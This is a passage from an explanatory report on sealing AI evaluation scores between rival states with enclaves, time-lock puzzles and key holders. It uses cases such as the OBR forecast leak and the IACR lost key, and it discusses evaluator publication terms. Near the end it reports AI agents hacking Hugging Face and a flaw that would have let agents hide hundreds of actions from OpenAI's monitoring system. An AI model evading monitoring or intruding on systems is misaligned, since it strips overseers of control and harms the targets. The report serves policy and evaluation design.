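Alternatively, the enclave could split the key into two random halves and put one in escrow and the other in a puzzle. A would then need both a very fast chip and k corrupt holders to read the score early, but B could read it only by solving the puzzle and getting the holders to cooperate.

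## When must an enclave lock the result, and what can its host still block?

Puzzles and key holders can let B open a sealed result it already has, but they can't get the result to B. The enclave that produces the result runs in A's building, on A's electricity and network.

Existing systems for private evaluation aren't designed to hold the result back. *TRUCE* (2024), a design for testing models on secret benchmarks, makes the results available after the run. In *Double Blind Evals*, the two parties choose beforehand who will receive the result, and the enclave releases it once the code has run. No published protocol appears to apply timed release to an AI evaluation between rivals. The protocol below combines known parts, and nobody has tested the combination.

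### Eight steps for A and B

1. *Agree the program and the date.* A and B read the source code, and each compiles it and records the fingerprint. The code contains the release date, either as a drand round or as a number of squarings. It also contains the public keys of both states and of several *depositories*, outside bodies such as universities that will store copies of the sealed result.
2. *Check the attestation.* A starts the enclave, which generates a new key pair. Each state sends it a random number. The attestation has to contain that number, because otherwise A could replay an old one, and it also contains the enclave's new public key.
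3. *Load the model and the test.* A sends the weights and B sends the questions, each encrypted so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. *Compute the score.* The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
5. *Seal the score.* Still inside the enclave, the program locks the score, signs the sealed file and erases the keys. Nobody has seen the score.
6. *Send the sealed result out.* The enclave sends it to B and the depositories, encrypting each copy for its recipient. The depositories forward a copy to A.
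7. *Confirm receipt.* Each depository signs a receipt and sends it to both states over its own network connection.
8. *Open the result.* If both states agree, they combine their halves of the opening value and read the score early. Otherwise they wait for day 90.

Step 1 works only if each state can compile the agreed source code and get exactly the program that runs in the enclave. The Gemini pilot in *Double Blind Evals* fell short of this in three ways. Outsiders couldn't reproduce individual builds of the operating system, because each build used private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, even though Google's model was the one being evaluated. Some of Google's proprietary code ran without full inspection, which the non-profit evaluator, AVERI, knew and accepted. Rival states would probably insist on fixing all three.

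The table shows what A would gain by cutting the power or the network at each step.

| Step | What A gains | What B is left with |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Agreement and attestation | It avoids the test | Clear evidence of a refusal |
| 3. Loading | It avoids the test and can blame a fault | Its questions, still secret |
| 4. Computing | It prevents a score | A broken run |
| 5. Sealing | It destroys a score it hasn't seen | A broken run |
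| 6. Sending | It blocks the result, if no copy has got out | Nothing, or a sealed result if one copy got out |
| 7. Receipts | A few hours of confusion | A sealed result |
| 8. Waiting | Nothing | The score on day 90 |

### The moment the lock binds

The lock binds A once a copy of the sealed result has reached somebody A doesn't control. Until then, A can destroy the result by switching off the machine. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key and destroys that key when the enclave stops. A backup on the machine's disk would become unreadable too, because the keys to the disk exist only in that memory.

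Enclave makers don't try to prevent this. In *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (2022), a talk about the chipmaker AMD's enclaves, Powell said that the company running the machine is "trusted for availability of the guest", meaning the protected software. Bertani et al. compare the four main commercial enclave technologies in *Confidential Computing*, and all four exclude attacks that shut down the protected software from the threats they cover. *Attestable Audits* also excludes attacks that only stop the service. This is reasonable for a commercial cloud, which would lose customers if it kept shutting them down, but A may have a good reason to shut down B's test.

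If the score is sealed inside the enclave, A can still shut the enclave down, but it must decide whether to do so before seeing the score. Pass, Shi and Tramèr use the same idea in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* for a coin toss between a server that has an enclave and a client that doesn't. The enclave tosses the coin, sends the outcome to the client over an encrypted channel, and shows it to the server one round later. The server can block the message, but it must decide before it knows the outcome. If the client receives nothing, it tosses its own coin, so the server gains nothing by blocking. B has no such fallback, because it can't work out the score of a model it doesn't have.

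A can also copy everything that leaves over its cables. If the enclave sent out a bare sealed file, A could keep one copy, block the rest, and open that copy on day 90. If A liked the score, it could then announce that it had repaired the network and found the missing file.

*Fairness in an Unfair World*, by Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in joint computations. The parties first compute an encrypted output, which opens only with proof that somebody has posted a certain token on a public bulletin board. Each party holds half of the token. If one party takes the encrypted output and quits, the other withholds its half and nobody can open the output. This is fair because either both parties learn the output or neither does. But either party can still keep the output sealed by withholding its half, so this scheme would give A and B a veto each.

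That is why, in step 6, the enclave encrypts each copy for its recipient and sends A's copy last. A then can't read what passes over its cables, even after day 90. A single depository loyal to A could still secretly give A a copy. To make this harder, the enclave could add another layer of encryption to the file and split that layer's key among the depositories.

### How a leak gives A an informed veto

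A has to decide blind only if it learns nothing about the score before the file is out, and ordinary software reveals a lot about it. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and the model takes two seconds to refuse a question and a minute to answer one in full. The run takes about 23 minutes if the model answers 20 questions and 71 minutes if it answers 70. An engineer who sees the run pass one hour knows that the model has answered more than half of the questions, and can cut the power before the enclave seals anything.

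The order of the questions can leak the score too. If they go from easy to hard and the program stops after ten failures in a row, the stopping time shows roughly how far the model got. If a test has a second part that runs only when the model does well on the first, the running time shows whether it did.

An attestation can also leak a secret score. *Attestable Audits* binds the result to the model and the test by signing hashes of all three, which is harmless there because the result is public. But if A saw the hash of a secret whole-number score between 0 and 100, it could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The public attestation should therefore cover the sealed file, and any attestation of the score should be locked inside that file. The sealed file must also be the same length for every score, so that its length doesn't reveal how many digits the score has.

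To close the timing leaks, the program should ask every question, in random order, and allot the same amount of time to each. With one minute per question, every run would take 100 minutes. The program also has to keep the chips busy for any time left after a question is finished, because A can watch how much power and memory the machine uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions early work on telling AI workloads apart by the power their chips draw. The researchers want to use this to check whether states are following the rules, but a host could use it to spy on a test. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* says that the threats its enclaves cover don't include a host monitoring shared resources. It advises programmers to write code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets.

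A might also leak the score on purpose. It supplies the code that runs its model, and could make that code pause briefly after every full answer. *Double Blind Evals* restricts hidden code to approved functions that send nothing over the network, but a pause can leak the score without using the network. The agreed program must therefore control the timing itself by running A's code in a sandbox and moving on only when the slot ends.

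A leak also changes what B can conclude from a broken run. Suppose that 60 of 200 such tests would produce a bad score, and that one run in twenty breaks by accident. If A can't see the scores and doesn't interfere, ten runs break, and about three of them would have produced a bad score. If a leak lets A stop every bad run, 67 runs break, and 60 of them would have produced a bad score. B can't easily tell which situation it is in, and if A's machine really did fail, A can't easily prove it.

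### When the host can open the machine

Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat current enclaves. If A hosts the machine in its own building, it can work on it undisturbed for as long as it likes, so it may be able to read the score and B's questions however carefully the program hides them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no fix for one reported method, because that method is outside the threats the product is meant to resist.

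B should therefore treat attestation from A's building as one piece of evidence among several. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that attestations from a data centre an adversary controls are probably not enough on their own against a state. It recommends adding enclosures that prevent tampering, or at least detect and record it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, also concluded that this technology can't secure an entire system by itself.

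*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same test on enclaves from several vendors, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. A would then have to break all of the enclaves to forge a result that everyone accepted, but only one to read the questions and the score. The extra enclaves therefore protect B against a false score but make an informed veto more likely.

### Making a broken run less useful

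The states can reduce what A gains by stopping the test if they have the program seal partial results. The program could divide the 100 questions into ten batches and send out a sealed result after each. If A cuts the power during the seventh batch, B already has the results for 60 questions, which are a fair sample because the questions come in random order. If the full score would have been 70, B's estimate would usually fall between about 62 and 78. After only one batch, the range would be roughly 42 to 98. A therefore gains less by stopping the run later, but it can still stop it before the first result is sent.

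B would need only one puzzle for this, not ten. The enclave could make a key pair at the start, lock the private key in the puzzle and erase its own copy. It would send out the puzzle before the first question and encrypt every batch with the public key. The batches would all have to be the same length and leave on a fixed timetable, or their length and timing would also leak information.

Moving the machine would stop A from cutting its power. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both states have verified, and discuss putting it on neutral ground. Baker and colleagues say that states still have to build, among other things, small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Such a site would help with physical attacks as well as power cuts. But A would have to send its encrypted weights to a building that others can enter, and in this example A has refused to let the weights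 leave the country. Bucknall and colleagues expect a neutral intermediary to be politically difficult for a similar reason, since the model's owner would give up some control over the evaluation. The neutral host could cut the power too, and either state might pressure it. Current enclaves are poorly suited to the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory, so the site might need new hardware.

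The agreement can leave the machine where it is and require A to rerun the test, with the same model and the same questions, if the depositories haven't issued receipts by a set deadline. The fingerprints in the new attestation would show whether A had swapped the model for a weaker one. After, say, five broken runs, the agreement could treat A as having refused the test. Under these rules, if A can't see the scores, it gains only a short delay by cutting the power.

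If A can see them, the same rule gives it several tries. A model can give different answers to the same questions, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order each time. If the model has a 70% chance of succeeding on each of 100 questions, a run will score 70 on average. By stopping up to four runs whose scores it dislikes and claiming the power failed, A could lower the average score of the run it lets through to about 66. Fixing the random choices in advance would reduce this variation but might not remove it.

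The release date shouldn't move when a run fails, or A could postpone disclosure by causing failures. A drand round keeps the date fixed automatically, so the result of a test that succeeds on day 20 still opens on day 90. With a puzzle, the program would have to use fewer squarings on each later attempt, such as eighty days' worth on day 10 and seventy on day 20.

If A won't let the weights leave the country, partial sealing combined with a duty to rerun looks like the best arrangement. Partial sealing reduces the incentive to stop a run late, and the duty to rerun reduces the incentive to stop it early. Both still depend on keeping the score hidden from A, so they would work much better in a room that both states guard.

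### Why the enclave shouldn't keep the time

Without the puzzle and the key holders, the enclave would have to hold the score itself until day 90. It would need a reliable clock and would have to run in A's building for all ninety days. A could cut the power at any time, even on day 89.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, explains that an enclave usually gets the time through the host's operating system, which controls the enclave's access to timers and the network. *Triad* (2023) describes two ways the host can exploit this. The host can freeze the enclave, which cannot tell afterwards how long it was stopped. The host can also slow the counter that the enclave uses to estimate the time.

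Some enclaves can now detect that the host has interrupted them. In Triad's design, an enclave that has lost track of time gets it from other enclaves, or from a remote time server if they can't provide it. *TriHaRd* (2025) reports an attack against this design in which delaying selected messages makes one machine's clock run at the wrong speed, and the error can spread to the other machines.

Another system, T3E, takes the time from a separate security chip. To stop the host from holding back the chip's messages, T3E lets the enclave use each timestamp only a limited number of times before it has to wait for a new one. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) points out that the right limit is hard to find, because a limit that is too low stalls honest work and one that is too high gives the host room to cheat. The chip's owner can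 also make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow, so day 90 on that clock could arrive after anywhere from about 68 to 133 real days.

Pass and colleagues proved that if only one side has an enclave, even a trusted clock inside it can't make every joint computation fair. Their proof relies partly on the fact that the side without an enclave can skip any waiting period by running its remaining steps immediately. Time-lock puzzles are meant to prevent this kind of skipping.

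They also showed that two enclaves with trusted clocks, one on each side, do not need a puzzle. The enclaves exchange their owners' inputs and compute the result, but set its release for a very distant time. They halve the wait with every message they exchange. If a dishonest side learns the result by round *r*, the other side learns it by round 2*r*. Choudhuri and colleagues object that the dishonest side could make this gap last minutes or hours. For A and B, the bigger problem is that A's weights would have to go into an enclave in B's building.

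In the eight-step protocol, the enclave doesn't need the date. The drand round or the number of squarings is a number in the program, and the drand network or B's own machine keeps time.

A could still exploit a pause by freezing the enclave just before step 5 and restarting it on day 91. The program would then lock the score to a drand round that had already passed, so anyone who could read the outgoing file could open it immediately. Encrypting each copy for its recipient keeps A from reading it. The depositories should also reject any file that arrives after, say, day 2, and the two states should treat the run as broken.

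## How have scheduled releases gone wrong?

No two rival states appear to have sealed an AI evaluation yet, so nobody can say how often such a release would fail. Other organisations have tried to keep forecasts, archives or votes sealed until an agreed time, and some have published accounts of what went wrong.

### Opened too early

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) writes the official economic forecast that accompanies the government's Budget and publishes it when the Chancellor, the finance minister, finishes the Budget speech. On 26 November 2025 the speech ended at 13:38, but the first reader downloaded the forecast at 11:35, an hour before the speech began. In its *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025), the OBR accepts that it had "inadvertently made it possible" to access the forecast early.

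The OBR had relied on a draft area of its website that everyone involved believed was closed to the public. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ, later investigated, and its *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) traces the failure to a plug-in called Download Monitor. By default, download requests go through the plug-in, which can refuse them before a set time. The OBR's site used an option that lets readers view PDFs in their browser, which exposed each file's direct address and bypassed the time limit. WordPress, the software behind the site, has its own scheduled-publication feature, which hides a file behind a login, according to The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress*, but the OBR had uploaded the forecast through the plug-in.

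The address was also easy to guess. BBC News (2025) reported that the previous year's file name ended in "Oct_2024" and the new one in "November_2025". From the afternoon before the Budget, people and programs requested the file 534 times before it existed. NCSC found that 520 of those requests very probably came from one automated tool, which tried the address every sixty to ninety seconds for hours at a time. The first successful download went to one of the tool's IP addresses.

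Reuters published figures from the forecast at 11:41, and two minutes later a journalist from another outlet alerted the OBR. Staff took another 24 minutes to remove the file, partly because the traffic had overloaded the site. By then people had downloaded 20,547 full copies. A separate company's servers, which store copies of busy pages, kept supplying the forecast until 16:16.

The first investigation counted 43 downloads. NCSC later counted at least 24,701, using logs that the OBR had to request from its hosting company. NCSC also found sixteen early requests for the March 2025 forecast, made before the Chancellor finished that day's speech. Nobody noticed the March leak for eight months, and logs for earlier forecasts were no longer available. The March leak is more worrying for A and B, because a government that got a document early would read it and keep quiet, whereas a news agency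 publishes it, which alerts the owner within minutes.

The NCSC recommended moving the forecasts to GOV.UK, the government's main website, and checking during each release for files that had become accessible too early. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site.

Uploading only an encrypted file would have prevented this leak, because the automated tool would have downloaded ciphertext, and the guessable address and stored copies would have exposed nothing readable. The OBR could have let everyone download the file the day before and published a short key after the speech. It couldn't have relied on a drand round to time the decryption, because nobody knew in advance that the speech would end at 13:38. Encrypting the upload also wouldn't have protected the readable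 PDF that staff emailed to the web developer at 11:02. A and B avoid this weakness if the enclave seals the score before any person sees it.

WikiLeaks lost control of an encrypted file of about 251,000 US diplomatic cables. In 2010 it was releasing the cables in stages so that journalists could first remove the names of people at risk. That July its founder, Julian Assange, gave the Guardian journalist David Leigh access to an encrypted copy and the passphrase. Leigh and a colleague printed the passphrase in a book in February 2011. According to CBS News, Leigh told the Associated Press that the passphrase was "obsolete and harmless" by then, because Assange had assured him that the site hosting the copy would expire within hours.

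But copies of the file had spread. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on Der Spiegel, reported that supporters building a public archive of cables already in the news had unknowingly copied the hidden file too. In a statement carried by Boing Boing (2011), the Guardian said that two versions encrypted with the same passphrase had apparently reached a file-sharing network, one of them on 7 December 2010. It denied that the cables in circulation came from the copy it had used. A reader commenting on Schneier (2011), *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published*, suggested instead that someone had merely renamed the original file.

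The public discovery came seven months after the book. On 31 August 2011, WikiLeaks (2011) called Leigh's disclosure "previously undetected", though its longer editorial, quoted by Boing Boing, said that word had been spreading privately for several months. WikiLeaks said it had kept silent for the past month because any comment would have pointed people to the passphrase. It could not lock the file again, so it sped up its own releases. *Guardian calls on WikiLeaks to scrap 'grossly irresponsible' release plans* reports that WikiLeaks published more than 120,000 cables in one week, after 20,000 in the previous nine months. WikiLeaks then published the whole archive unedited.

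In *Wikileaking a Cryptography Lesson*, Blaze explains the mistake about the passphrase. A login password becomes useless once its owner changes it, but a decryption key keeps working on every saved copy of the file.

Stronger encryption would have made no difference, because nobody broke the encryption. Encrypting the file under the Guardian's public key would have been safer, because there would have been no passphrase to print. In A and B's protocol, the enclave makes a fresh key for each result and no person ever learns it. But the two states deliberately give copies of the sealed result to several depositories, so if the key did leak, they couldn't make the result secret again either.

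### Never opened

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, had to cancel an election in 2025 because it couldn't decrypt the result. IACR (2025) had announced that members would choose three directors and four officers through Helios, an online voting system. Three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and the system needed all three shares.

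According to the association's statement, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), that rule existed to prevent any two trustees from colluding to learn the outcome or read individual votes. As heise online's *WTF* puts it, the cryptographers seem to have thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his. The IACR announced this on 21 November and opened a new vote the same day with the same candidates. Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that the IACR lowered the threshold to two of three and promised clearer written procedures, and that Yung resigned as trustee. IACR (2024) had already carried the abstract of a paper on elections in June 2024, with a warning that the use of trustees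 "is more challenging than it might seem".

Nobody could count the votes here because the encryption worked as designed. The IACR could have locked a spare copy of the election key in a time-lock puzzle, but whoever solved it could then have read individual votes, which should stay secret permanently. A and B could use such a backup safely because they want the whole message to open. But they would find it much harder to start again than the IACR, which only had to ask its members to vote a second time, because A could refuse to repeat the test. A lost share might then give A the veto that the lock was supposed to remove.

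A network of key holders can also shut down before its messages are due. Before quicknet, the League of Entropy ran fastnet, launched on 1 March 2023. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, explains that fastnet's software used the same label for two kinds of calculation, although a forthcoming technical standard recommended a different label for each. The signatures were still secure, but programs that followed the standard couldn't verify them. Nobody noticed the fault for about three months, until someone tried to check the signatures with software written in another programming language.

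The League considered running the old and new networks side by side, which would have increased the load on its members' machines by 90%. It voted instead to cut fastnet from 21 nodes to 14 and shut it down in December 2023, after which the members would delete their shares. Any message locked to a date after that could never be decrypted. The shutdown was later postponed, and a notice on the blog that carries McClurg's post-mortem gave users until 31 October 2024 to move.

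Nobody knows whether anyone lost a message this way. Romailler points out that drand can't identify its users, so it also couldn't warn them individually. Five months' notice was enough for a ninety-day lock, since one made on the day of the announcement would have opened around 1 October. A one-year lock made that day would have opened about seven months after the planned closing date.

Romailler advised people with longer locks to re-encrypt their messages for the new network. That works for someone who still has the original message, but A and B would have only the sealed result, because the enclave would have erased everything else. A closing network could sign all its remaining rounds before deleting the shares, but that would open every message early. For a treaty, it would be better to forbid the key holders from deleting anything until the last result had opened. The enclave could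 also lock the same key to two networks run by different groups.

### Lost shares against leaked ones

The IACR's two thresholds show why no single setting is safest. Suppose each of three holders has a 2% chance of losing its share before day 90 and a separate 2% chance of leaking it, and that the holders' risks are independent of one another.

If the result needs all three shares, it opens only when nobody loses one. The chance of that is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the release fails 5.9% of the time. If any two shares are enough, at least two holders have to lose theirs before the release fails:

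3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012, or 0.12%

For a leak to happen, all three holders have to leak under the stricter rule, which has a chance of 0.02³, but only two have to under the looser one.

| Shares needed | Chance that the result never opens | Chance that it opens early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

On these figures, the IACR's change cuts the number of results that never open from 588 in 10,000 to about 12, roughly a fiftyfold reduction. It also multiplies the risk of early opening by 148, but that risk was so small that the number opening early rises from practically none to only about 12 in 10,000.

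The looser rule also lets the holders replace a lost share. Each week, they could sign a harmless test number to show that they still have their shares. If a check on day 30 showed that one of the three had lost its share, the other two could issue a new set. When all three shares are necessary, the same check can reveal a loss sooner, but the remaining two holders can't repair it.

Having more holders reduces both the risk of never opening and the risk of opening early. With nine holders and a threshold of five, each risk is about one in 2.7 million.

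### Why failures come together

A figure like one in 2.7 million is not credible, because it depends on nine organisations failing independently. The fastnet plan shows that failures can be far from independent. With a threshold of 11 among 21 nodes, the system still works if ten nodes lose their shares, but not if all the members vote to delete theirs. Shared software also makes failures less independent. A flaw in drand exposed every operator's node for eight months.

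Even a small risk common to all holders can far outweigh their separate risks. Suppose a single fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying every share. If two of three holders are needed to open the result, the chance that it never opens rises from 0.12% to 0.22%. If five of nine are needed, the chance rises from one in 2.7 million to about one in a thousand. The six extra holders still help, but almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault. A and B would gain more by choosing holders with different software, staff and governments than by adding a tenth holder.

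Leaks are even less independent, because someone may be trying to cause them. The tool that kept requesting the OBR's file shows how persistent an interested outsider can be over a single forecast. If A finds a bribe or software flaw that works on one key holder, it will try it on the others. Suppose success with one of the three gives A an even chance with each of the others. The chance of early opening then rises from 0.12% to 4.4% if two shares are enough. If all three are needed, it rises from 0.0008% to 1.5%, which is nearly 1,900 times as high.

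Separate safeguards can also fail together because people rely on one and grow careless with the other. To read the WikiLeaks cables, an outsider needed both the file and the passphrase. Leigh thought it safe to print the passphrase because he believed the file was gone. Frontline's *Why Were the Unredacted State Department Cables Released?* (2011) quotes Der Spiegel's description of the affair as "a series of mistakes made by several different people", but at least one of those mistakes depended on a false belief about the other safeguard. Similarly, someone holding a share for A and B could assume that a stolen share is harmless because a thief would need four more.

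### Requiring both locks or either

A puzzle and a group of key holders are useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons. A power cut in B's computer room doesn't affect the key holders, and a court order against the key holders doesn't stop B from squaring. The enclave can require both to open the result, or allow either one to open it alone.

An example with invented figures shows how much this choice matters. In this example, the group of three holders has a threshold of two, and the holders fail independently. There is a 2% chance that B's squaring goes wrong and isn't finished by day 90, and a 10% chance that A has a chip fast enough to solve the puzzle early.

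| Arrangement | Chance that B can't read the result on day 90 | Chance that A can read it early |
|---|---|---|
| Key holders alone | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Puzzle alone | 2% | 10% |
| Both necessary | 2.1% | 0.012% |
| Either sufficient | 0.0024% | 10.1% |

Requiring both locks protects well against early opening, but the release fails if either lock fails. Accepting either lock makes a failed release very unlikely, but lets A in through the weaker one.

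The two states can avoid much of that drawback by using the puzzle as a slow backup, set for the fastest chip that A could plausibly have. The risk of early opening then falls back towards 0.12%. B would normally get the result from the key holders on day 90. It would need the puzzle only if the key holders had lost their shares, closed down or refused, and it could then still read the result, but after day 90.

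The delay could still last years if B had only ordinary processors. That may be tolerable after an accident, but it would benefit a government that had pressured the key holders, so B would need its own fast chip.

The slow backup seems better for an agreement meant to remove a veto. Requiring both would suit a result that could do more harm if opened early than if kept closed, such as a file that included dangerous answers as well as the score.

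Neither arrangement helps if the program that seals the result has a bug, because that program prepares both locks. A and B could check for bugs by first using the same software and key holders to seal a harmless message that opens after a week. The NCSC recommends this sort of testing for the OBR's forecasts, and the League planned to rehearse closing fastnet by closing its test network first. The trial would also show whether every key holder could find its share.

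## Can there be a review period without giving the veto back?

A release can go as planned and still do harm. The file might open on day 90, for the right readers, and contain a wrong score, a usable answer to a weapons question or one of A's trade secrets. Nobody could recall it afterwards, just as WikiLeaks could not recall its cables. A review period would let somebody check the result before release and hold it back if necessary, but a state with that power could block an embarrassing result by calling it harmful.

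A *stop rule* sets who may halt a scheduled release, on what grounds and by when. A and B need one that can halt a dangerous release without giving either of them a veto.

### Harm from a release that works

Suppose the marking program mistakes polite refusals for answers. The model should have scored 20, but the program gives it 70 and the enclave seals that score. Attestation won't catch this, because it shows which program ran, not whether the program marks correctly. On day 90, B accuses A of building a weapons tool. It could be just as bad if a poor test gave a capable model 20 and B stopped worrying. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that more time and access would reduce both kinds of mistake. They note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet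 4.5.

The states can correct a wrong score by publishing evidence of the mistake, although B may have acted on the score by then. They cannot undo the release of a true statement that should have stayed secret. If the file includes the model's answers, a high score on a weapons test means the file contains good answers about weapons. The file may also show how B got past the model's refusals.

Findings about safeguards carry a similar risk. In the summer of 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified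 the fixes. Publishing the details before a patch existed could have helped anyone who wanted to misuse those agents.

Raw data that looks harmless can reveal trade secrets. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use those probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

Somebody has to read a file before day 90 to judge whether it contains anything like this, and the lock exists to prevent that. If A reads it, A learns the score first and knows whether it wants a stop. If B reads it, B already has the information that the release was meant to provide. Outside reviewers avoid both problems, but they would know the score early, and both governments would have a reason to pressure them.

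### What AI companies let evaluators publish

AI companies and their evaluators have been arguing about the same thing, but over contracts rather than encryption. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two people who said that as recently as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals.

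Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

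A rule that lets companies remove confidential information could also let them remove evidence of danger, because the two are often the same material. For example, a training method may be commercially valuable and also the reason a model behaves badly. A company could remove the description of that method in good faith and leave readers with a conclusion they can't check.

METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident shows how company review can work in practice. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The researchers planned to visit OpenAI for two days but spent six there over three trips, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They told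 readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also acknowledged that their worry about deterring other companies from inviting evaluators in after an incident influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

So writers who hope for access next time can soften a report even if nobody has a formal veto over it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made this point to Reuters about evaluators in general. The program that seals A and B's score avoids this problem because nobody drafts anything after learning the result.

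The monitoring review had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. CNA reports that METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

OpenAI announced its next arrangement on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. The first three assess how models behave and how well developers monitor them, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. The blog thezvi quotes Apollo's more detailed terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's.

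| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| What OpenAI may ask it to remove | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What it may not publish | Information from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
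| What it may say about the gaps | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it raises the disagreement first with its contact at OpenAI, then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which receives the unredacted findings. A finding can therefore reach people with authority over the company even if the public never sees it. No board oversees both A and B, so they would need to create something to fill that role.

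The length of the review matters as much as its scope, because a review with no end date works as a veto. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors ask for time to fix findings before publication. The protocols for the pilot provide for "responsible disclosure periods". Transluce's announcement says that OpenAI will receive Transluce's report in advance but does not specify how many days.

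The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Goodfire will also publish findings.

Critics concentrated on what the assessors would be able to see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of them could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure would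 make it easy for the company to hide things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't leave OpenAI with the final say over so much of it. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Its protocols also have to protect secrets from visitors who may later work with a competitor, which seems a fair concern. Still, the critics have identified a problem that no publication clause can fix. A company can control a result by deciding what an evaluator sees, and it then has less need to edit what the evaluator writes. For A and B, the equivalent would be A supplying a weaker model than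 the one it uses.

For rivals, the most useful term is the right to say what is missing from a report. This stops the other side from presenting a partial report as complete, though it doesn't restore the missing evidence.

### The ninety-day rule in software security

People who find flaws in software have faced this problem for longer. A vendor wants time to repair a flaw before criminals hear of it, but if publication requires the vendor's consent, the vendor may never make the repair. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI privately reports flaws it finds in other companies' products and usually publishes them only once the vendor or maintainer agrees.

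Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, sets a deadline instead. It tells the vendor about a flaw and publishes the details 90 days later if the vendor hasn't fixed it. Under the policy adopted in 2021, a vendor that meets the deadline gets 30 more days before the details appear, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days to fix it.

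The team began allowing exceptions after a public dispute with Microsoft. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month Google added a grace period of up to fourteen days for vendors with a fix scheduled within that time. It has also made rare exceptions for extreme cases, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Project Zero reported them in June 2017, and the details stayed private until January 2018 because chipmakers and operating-system developers had to coordinate their repairs.

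Vendors mostly meet the deadline. Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) counts 346 flaws that were reported between 2019 and 2021 and later fixed. Vendors fixed 294 (85%) within ninety days, 34 in the grace period and 18 later. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline, since vendors were also getting better at releasing updates.

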